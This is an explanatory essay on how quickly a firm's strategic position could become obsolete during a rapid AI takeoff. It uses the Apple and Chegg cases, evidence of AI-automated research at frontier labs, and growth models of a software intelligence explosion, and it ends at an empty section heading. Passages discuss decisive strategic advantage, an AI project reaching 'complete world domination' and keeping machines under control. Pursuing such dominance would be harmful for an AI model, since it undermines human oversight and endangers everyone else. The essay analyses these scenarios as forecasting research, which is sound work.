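# Strategic planning under rapid AI takeoff: how quickly a firm's position could become obsolete

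## What a rapid takeoff is and which firms it threatens

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last. A rapid takeoff would take months or a few years, usually on the assumption that AI systems would by then be doing most of the work of improving AI. Companies order chips, hire staff and design products based on what they expect years ahead. If AI made several years of its usual progress in one year, those expectations could be wrong before companies had finished acting on them.

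Apple ran into a mild form of this problem when it tried to rebuild its voice assistant, Siri. In June 2024 it promised a Siri that would draw on a user's emails, messages and photos, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. *Delayed Apple Siri features could arrive with Gemini's help* (Shivam, 2026) reports that most of those features were still missing in January 2026. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the new Siri had not become reliable enough in the time the company expected. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini, having judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for them. Apple presented the assistant again in June 2026, as Siri AI, according to *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024* (Bonifacic,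 2026).

By Federighi's account, the delay came from Apple's own error rates rather than from Google's progress. But even without a takeoff, Google's progress changed what Apple did next, and by 2026 Apple preferred to build on a model from Google, a competitor in smartphones.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training a model requires computing hardware (specialised chips in large data centres), data (text, code, images and practice problems) and algorithms, which determine the model's design and how it learns. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to reduce its errors. In later stages, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as programming problems, and the software reinforces what worked.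 The developer then tests the model and deploys it, often to its own staff before customers.

AI hardware and software improve at very different speeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, distinguish the two in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Better software, which in their usage covers data, algorithms, code and research methods, can be used in further research almost at once. Training a new model can slow this down, since a large run can take three months or more, but developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

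AI now does a large part of the software work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). In engineering, staff can give Claude, Anthropic's model, a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In research, it can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified.

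An Anthropic project suggests where the limit lay in the spring of 2026. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

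Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A tool with that record can rescue a session that has gone wrong, but it isn't yet ready to direct research. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails at some plainer work, including some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

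The physical steps have changed least. AI helps design chips and generates some of the training data for later models, but it can't yet build a chip factory or a power line faster than people can.

### From Good's argument to today's terms

The idea behind a rapid takeoff is older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which ultraintelligent machines produce all later machines. Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile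 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often omit this condition, though the talk *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes it in full.

Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but it doesn't establish how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that designs its own successor may still advance slowly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore treated the question as one of growth rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good also assumed a more broadly capable machine than the argument needs. A machine that was very good only at AI research could start the process, even if it were poor at law or plumbing, and this is the scenario AI companies now have in mind.

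Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, means AI systems contributing to the design of better AI systems, with or without human help, and it has already begun. Anthropic uses the phrase only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that nobody has reached that stage. "Full" recursive self-improvement is a clearer name for this narrower sense. Much of the public argument over whether AI "is improving itself" comes from people using the two senses interchangeably.

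A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Recursive self-improvement is not enough to produce one, because even if AI did all the research, progress could settle at a steady pace or fade if new ideas became scarce quickly enough. Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The loop concerns software because software can improve quickly. More and better chips could also contribute to a takeoff, but they take longer to arrive.

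Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer keeps the same chips for a year but finds methods that get four times as much out of them, its effective compute quadruples. If it also doubles its chips, its effective compute grows eightfold. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-led research at a single company yields roughly a fourfold gain each year. The measure is useful because it puts better methods and new data centres on one scale, but it is rough, since some methods help only in very large models.

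A year of progress is the AI improvement made in twelve months at some stated earlier pace, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic's models had been gaining a little under 16 points a year on a composite index of benchmark scores. Claude Mythos Preview came out two months later and scored about 8 points higher, according to a reading of Anthropic's graph in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. At the earlier pace, 8 points is six months of progress, while a line fitted to the scores gives more than eight months. But Anthropic also fitted a trend that starts one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, and rises almost 29 points a year. At that pace, the same gain is a little over three months of progress.

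Chan and colleagues use growth equations with very uncertain inputs to forecast progress at ten times today's pace. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI speeds up AI research considerably, but people still direct it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The AI served largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. OpenAI has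 announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and wants an automated researcher by March 2028, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not crossed the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

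### Three kinds of firm

A rapid takeoff would reach companies by different routes, depending on what they sell.

The leading developer earns its money from a model that does things no other model can. Much of the pressure on its plans comes from its own research, because each new model makes the last one look dated, along with the pricing, staffing and product schedule built around it. Anthropic has already experienced a small version of this. Once Claude was producing far more code, code review became the bottleneck, and a staffing plan that assumed engineers would write the code themselves would have assigned them to the wrong work.

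A trailing developer has to commit money to chips, data and a training run without knowing how far ahead the leader will be when the run ends. The value of its model depends on what the leader is selling by then. If progress were ten times faster than today, the leader would advance as much during a three-month run as it now does in thirty months, and a model that looked competitive when it was planned could be hard to sell at any price.

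Most firms don't train frontier models. For them, AI matters when it can replace their product or make it cheaper to produce. Replacement is the more visible danger. Cheaper production benefits customers, but a firm that prospers because few others can afford its large expert staff may lose that protection when a small entrant can do the same work. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, though it is describing a product it sells. If that is right, the most exposed firms would be those whose work happens mainly on a screen.

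Some companies belong in more than one of these groups. Apple, for example, trails the leaders in AI models but is also an established maker of phones and computers, which better AI might make more useful.

### Positions and plans

Apple's case also shows why it helps to distinguish an obsolete position from an obsolete plan. A firm's position is whatever lets it earn more than its rivals, such as a loyal customer base, a patent, lower costs or a model nobody can match. It is obsolete once it no longer brings in those extra earnings. A firm's plan is a sequence of commitments, each of which makes sense only if certain things turn out to be true later. The plan is obsolete when the remaining steps aren't worth taking, whatever the firm has already spent on the earlier ones.

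Apple kept its position even though its plan for Siri failed. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion and a new high in the number of its devices in use. Customers evidently did not buy iPhones for the assistant, but these figures don't show whether they will keep buying them if AI assistants become the main way people use a phone.

Chegg, an American company that sells study help to students by subscription, had the opposite experience. Its position rested on a large library of checked questions and answers. Management saw the threat early, and in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chegg launched CheggMate, a tutoring service built with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Entrepreneur. Fortune (2025) recounts that Chegg had trained the service on its own library and that its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, pitched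 it as a personal tutor students could trust. The plan seemed sensible, since newcomers had no such library. But Rosensweig also told investors that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value. Gizmodo reports that CheggMate did nothing to help, that the shares were 99% below their peak by November 2024, and that Chegg went on to cut 388 jobs, 45% of its workforce.

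ChatGPT may not be the only cause of Chegg's decline, since Chegg has also sued Google, claiming that the AI summaries in Google's search results exploit its content. Chegg carried out the central step of its plan, but this made little difference once students could get passable answers elsewhere.

Apple's recovery depended on Google having a better model and being willing to supply it. Chegg could not buy such a remedy, and a trailing developer might not be able to either. During a takeoff, the leader could have reasons to refuse to supply its best model, because that model would also be its best tool for research. The systems behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were unreleased, The Indian Express reports, so no competitor could license them.

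## How a head start of a few months becomes a large gap

A trailing developer that cannot license the leader's best model has to build its own, and being late is a bigger disadvantage when AI is improving quickly. A head start is the calendar time by which a follower trails the leader, say six months. A capability gap is the difference between what their systems can do on the same day. "Lead" can mean either, and people arguing about takeoff often switch between the two meanings.

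Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds catch-up time, which is how long a follower would take to draw level if the leader stood still. The paper models two countries considering a pause in AI development, but the definitions fit companies too. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind can need twelve months to catch up, or fewer than five, depending on where its progress comes from and how many chips it has.

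### The same six months at different speeds

Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does, at the same speed, six months later. Its best system today is the one the leader had six months ago, so the capability gap is the progress the leader has made since then. The head start stays at six months, but the gap grows whenever the leader speeds up.

The gap can be measured in effective compute, which this example assumes grows tenfold with each year of progress at the 2026 pace. Tenfold is a round figure, which would result from combining the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei attributes to human-led research with two and a half times as many chips. At the 2026 pace, a leader with a six-month head start makes half a year of progress in that time and has 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the follower's effective compute. At three times that pace, the leader makes a year and a half of progress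 in the same six months, and the ratio is 10^1.5, or about 32. At ten times the 2026 pace, the leader makes five years of progress, and the ratio is 10^5, or 100,000. In general, the ratio is 10^(pace × head start in years), where pace is a multiple of the 2026 pace.

| Leader's pace | Progress made in six months | Gap if effective compute grows tenfold per year of progress | Gap if it grows fourfold |
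|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Three times | 18 months | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| Ten times | 5 years | 100,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

The last column counts only Amodei's software gain. It is the fairer figure if the number of chips stays fixed and "ten times the pace" means that software alone improves ten times as fast. Using this lower growth rate shrinks the fastest case by a factor of about 100, so the 100,000 figure is too sensitive to the growth rate to serve as a forecast. But at either growth rate, a faster pace turns the same head start into a larger gap. With tenfold growth at ten times the pace, a one-month head start produces a 7-fold gap, more than twice what six months produce at the ordinary pace.

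A system with 100,000 times as much effective compute isn't 100,000 times as useful. Chan and colleagues offer a comparison closer to what customers would notice. In 2023, the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By September 2026, they could complete tasks that take hours to days. A leader moving at ten times the ordinary pace would make those roughly three years of progress in under four months. A follower six months behind would be trying to sell a system more out of date than a 2023 model is now.

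The gap takes months to become large. Suppose the leader's pace jumps tenfold overnight. The gap that day is still about 3-fold. Three months later, the leader's last six months include three at the old pace and three at the new one, which add up to 2.75 years of progress at the old pace and a gap of about 560-fold. The gap reaches 100,000-fold only after six months, and it stays there as long as both companies keep moving at the new pace. A real acceleration would probably be more gradual. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if research keeps producing gains as their central estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appears.

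This contradicts part of a common belief about automated research. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect a dominant AI power believe that once research is automated, any gap could only grow, ever faster, until even a small initial lead became insurmountable. But the ratio between two companies on the same path grows only while the pace keeps rising, and even then the follower passes every milestone six months after the leader. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) claims more cautiously that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

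In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains that his 2019 argument made the same mistake, confusing a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in clock time. He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating down a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds behind is still three seconds behind at the bottom. He thinks the time lead shrinks if most of the progress is available to everyone.

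### If the leader reaches a ceiling

Ord expects something to stop explosive growth eventually, so that the steep rise turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. If the leader runs out of improvements when the gap is 100,000-fold, and the follower continues along the same path at ten times the ordinary pace, the gap closes as quickly as it opened. It falls to about 300-fold after three months and 7-fold after five months, and is gone after six.

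That favorable result for the follower assumes that it could have made the same progress without the leader. Gan's follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. In the simplest version of the model, its own research adds a fixed amount each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

For example, a follower 100 units behind a leader that has stopped might start by closing 16.7 units a month, fast enough to catch up in six months if it kept that speed. Of those units, 13.3 come from copying and 3.3 from its own work. When half the gap is left, copying yields only 6.7 units a month and the follower's speed has fallen to 10. Near the end its speed is little more than 3.3, and catching up takes about twelve months in total. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*d*, where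 *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example, *d* is 0.133 and *u* is 4.

So a follower that looks close behind may be close only because it can copy the leader. How far this applies to AI companies is uncertain. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and inferred from them that copying must supply about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody measured. In the model, copying also gets faster as the gap widens, which seems doubtful for very large gaps. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, compares a distant follower to a cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the riders in front.

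A leader that slows down is much harder to pass than one that stops. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would. The follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date, so the leader can stay ahead by putting less than 1% of its computing power into capability research. It could not slow down like this against an equally strong follower.

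### If the follower has more chips

More chips can compensate for older software, since both count towards effective compute. At the ordinary pace, a follower could make up the six-month gap by multiplying its chips by 3.2, which a rich company might manage. At three times the pace, it would need 32 times as many chips. At ten times the pace, it would need 100,000 times as many, which no company could buy in time at any price.

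Chips also speed up the research itself, and this could matter more. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power devoted to research doubles its pace. If the leader needs twelve months to get from roughly human-level research ability to some ceiling, a follower with four times the research chips needs six. The follower could therefore start six months later and reach the ceiling on the same day.

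In Gan's full model, giving the follower the same computing power as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4. This is shorter than the leader's six-month head start because computing power keeps growing, so the follower has more chips at each stage than the leader had at that stage. The hardware advantage helps little if the takeoff is very short. If the leader needed only three months to reach the ceiling, it would get there three months before the follower started, however many chips the follower owned.

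### If customers cannot use the difference

A company can fall far behind technically and still keep its customers if its product is good enough for their work. Someone who wants a meeting summary gains little from a model that could also run a research laboratory. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes this view of AI in general. It argues that being two years behind means having slightly worse AI, and that the race can be lost outright only in a hard takeoff, in which AI crosses some threshold and then improves itself without apparent limit.

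At the ordinary pace, the present market fits that description fairly well. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied ratings from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, so a developer within that range still beats the leader more than a third of the time.

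The followers made up ground mainly where they were weakest. Raman and colleagues compared successive releases in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and found that a gap 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, those within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic that the researchers could match to ratings. Use also spread across more developers. The effective number of developers, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

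These results count against the idea that a head start of a few months already wins the market. They are weaker evidence about the capability gap itself. Ratings could converge because the followers caught up, or because voters find it hard to tell two good answers apart. The leaderboard also leaves out the models that would matter most in a takeoff, which are those that developers keep for their own research.

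The OpenRouter data suggest that customers will accept a model somewhat behind the best, though most stay fairly near the top. Whether they would still accept one if progress were ten times faster depends on the task. They probably would for summarising a meeting. But a drug company choosing between a model that can propose a good experiment and one that can plan a whole research programme would have strong reason to switch to the second, even if the first would have been ahead a year earlier.

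### Bostrom's comparison

*Superintelligence* asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to decide the future by itself. Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). He argues that whether any project gets there depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how long the second project to develop a technology usually lags behind the first.

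To estimate that interval, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months in building a fission bomb and 36 months in building a fusion bomb. The interval was 4 months for launching a satellite, 1 month for launching a person into space, 4 months for an intercontinental missile, and 60 months for a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads.

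If a takeoff took hours, days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it took many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would get overwhelmingly far ahead. If it took months or a few years, it would last about as long as the historical intervals between a leader and its followers, so the leader might finish alone or others might begin before it finished.

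Two projects can end up far apart even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. After nine months, the leader reaches a crossover point, beyond which its AI contributes more to further improvement than all the people working on it, inside and outside the project. Three months later, it reaches strong superintelligence. The follower is then six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover, and most of the growth comes after that point. Gan's illustrative takeoff has a similar shape. It lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three.

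Both timetables are assumptions, and a lot depends on how late the acceleration comes. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that if most of the improvement during the first nine months, before the crossover, comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as quickly.

### Do the cases fit firms?

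The Cold War cases are reasonable evidence about how long head starts last. Those head starts ranged from one month to five years, and the four to eight months that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project is well inside that range. But there are only six cases, all with the same two competitors, and they vary so widely around the average that a planner can learn little from them about how long a follower would take to catch up.

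The cases also record when each country first gained a capability it had entirely lacked, such as a working fission bomb. AI companies, by contrast, sell systems that improve by degrees, and a customer can do useful work with the second-best. Bostrom acknowledges that large software projects might be a closer analogy, but it is hard to say when one caught up with another because developers release software in instalments and rival products do different things.

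Another of his examples may be a better comparison. Cryptographers working for the British government knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently and made them public in 1976 and 1978. The British had a head start of several years that their rivals could not see. An AI company that keeps its best model for internal use could have a similar hidden lead, and a competitor who judged the gap by released products would plan for too small a gap.

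Countries and companies also differ in size and in what they can do with an advantage. In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread because a small group does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That budget now looks small beside those of frontier AI companies, which, according to Chan and colleagues, are investing more relative to the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together. By Christiano's reasoning, a company spending $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain, which is still very large but no longer sounds absurd given how much a head start can grow.

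A company also usually wants to sell its invention. Christiano expects a small group to sell or lease a new technology before the group could use it to dominate anyone, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace adds that copies of one AI system might work for many owners. The system could then be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving its developer control over what the copies do. A government can also tax a successful company, break it up or take it over, as Bostrom notes, whereas the Soviet Union had no such authority over the United States.

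Together, these factors make a decisive strategic advantage harder for a company to reach than for a country. That is much less reassuring for the company's competitors, because it can ruin their business plans without dominating the world, just by winning the customers those plans depend on.

Faster progress also reduces the head start needed to do damage. In his review, Kokotajlo stands by one part of his original argument, that if a 30-year technological lead was enough for domination during and after the industrial revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough at 10 to 100 times that pace. The 30-year premise is a guess about history, but the scaling also applies to commerce, where a smaller lead can do damage. If a product usually becomes unsellable once it is three years out of date, at ten times the pace it becomes unsellable after less than four months.

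### What the leader can do in the meantime

If the leader eventually reaches a ceiling, or the follower makes up for lost time with more chips, the gap is temporary. The outcome then depends on how much the leader can do before the gap closes. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month head start gives the leader five years' worth of AI research, but still only six months for construction, contract negotiations and court proceedings. The leader could release several generations of product in that time.

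Forethought makes the same point about countries. If a country runs far ahead and then reaches the limits of technology, others catch up, unless it has used its lead to acquire something that outlasts its technical advantage. A brief appendix applies this reasoning to a company trying to produce more than the rest of the world combined. The company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI, and it must own most of the world's factories, machines and other productive equipment before a competitor automates AI research too.

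The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. Suppose, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of its own and then has nine months left. To overtake everyone else, it would have to double its capital every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought originally thought growth this fast was unlikely, estimating a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, the company would have roughly $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note to the piece, rapid doubling is more plausible starting from the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, but the overall conclusion is still that a company could conceivably outgrow the world and probably wouldn't.

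## Whether AI-run research would speed itself up

A six-month head start becomes a 100,000-fold gap only if the leader reaches ten times today's pace and sustains it. Automation would probably speed up a developer's research at first, because the developer could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. After that, the pace would keep rising only if the AI workforce grew fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

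### The growth model

Economists compare the two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adapts the model to a developer that has handed all its research to AI. The central quantity is software efficiency, S, which doubles when a new method gets the same performance from half the computing power.

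Research takes labour (L) to think of ideas and write code, and experiment compute (C) to test them. The model combines the two into one research input, R = L^α × C^(1 − α), where α is the weight on labour. If α is one-third, a developer with eight times the labour and the same experiment compute has only twice the research input.

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so progress rises with R^λ, where λ is normally below 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the speed. Ideas also get harder to find as the obvious ones run out, which the model captures by dividing by S^β. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth that a given research input produces. Putting these together, with *a* as a constant that sets the scale:

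growth rate of S = *a* × R^λ ÷ S^β

With human researchers, growth slows unless the company keeps hiring people or buying chips. Full automation gives the company another source of labour. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour (L) rises in proportion to software efficiency (S).

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be at the start. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and on one research benchmark AI models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

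Now hold experiment compute fixed, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires. R then rises with S^α, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα − β). Every time software efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden simplify this by defining p = λα and r = λα/β. Since β equals p/r, the factor is:

2^(p(1/r − 1))

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The other parameter, p, determines how strongly the doubling times shorten or lengthen.

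Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.09 times | 2.2 months | 15 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.94 times | 0.6 months | 8 months |

The threshold at r = 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but less over the first year or two. Even at r = 0.8, where progress slows over time, the developer in this example starts so fast that it gets a thousandfold gain in 15 months, which can still ruin a competitor's plans.

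Taken literally, the model also predicts that at r = 1.2 infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months, because each is about 6% shorter than the last. That is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, and Davidson and Houlden lower r step by step as software nears a ceiling.

### Estimating r from past research

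No developer has fully automated its research, so estimates of r have to come from years when people did the work. If software efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year while research input doubled every two years, r would be 2. This ratio is λ/β. It leaves out α, so it applies when the number of chips for experiments grows along with the number of researchers.

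Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made such estimates for three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

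Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort because ideas spread between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise r, since research inputs probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. The output data are also limited, because they had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield and had to assume it was constant.

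Computer chess has better output data, because ratings track the strength of chess programs over time. An earlier estimate put r for chess at 0.83, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.12. This figure can't safely be applied to language models, but an estimate below 1 in the field with the best data is some evidence against an explosion.

A second problem affects forecasts of speed more than it affects r. Ho and Whitfill's λ averages 1.40 across the three subfields, which would mean that doubling the research input more than doubles the pace. They call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is reliable even if λ and β are not. Chan and colleagues, however, use the separate values of λ and β to calculate that the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. With the same ratio and a p of 0.5, that rise would take more than three and a half years. It would also require a 16-million-fold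 gain in software efficiency instead of a gain of about 360-fold, and software might reach its limits first.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data from OpenAI. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew roughly threefold a year. If compute is weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That puts r just under 1, without allowing for a shortage of chips.

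### Limited compute for experiments

That allowance is large. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After adjusting for items such as staff shares, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of the research budget at about two-thirds. In a competitive market, that share indicates how much compute contributes to research, so labour has a weight of one-third. If AI multiplies only the labour, r falls to a third of the original estimate. For language models, r drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval drops from 3.21 to 1.07.

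Davidson and Houlden are more optimistic, with a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They too account for limited compute, but they also account for AI researchers becoming smarter, not just more numerous.

The one-third weight assumes that labour is a moderately good substitute for missing chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its compute per employee by σ%. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers end up waiting for chips.

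In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes, with σ at 2.58.

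Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, a falling price per calculation doesn't make experiments cheaper. The cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, they estimate σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

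The two values have opposite implications for an explosion:

| Labour and experiment compute | Progress accelerates if | Result for language models, with λ/β at 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ/β is above 1 | Accelerates |
| In between (σ = 1, labour's weight one-third) | λ/β is above 3 | Fades |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as software improves | Runs short of compute |

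Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, though the estimate depends on that number. In the first version, pricing compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

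Even if labour and compute are complements, software progress could speed up a lot before compute limited it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case of mild complementarity, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That limit would do little to protect a competitor that had expected the ordinary pace. But the limit depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute have equal weight and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles the pace.

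Much therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets the same chips run twice as many experiments of a given size. But if the developer uses the saved compute to train a larger model, and experiments must grow with it, the number of useful experiments doesn't change. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover.

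### More researchers or better ones

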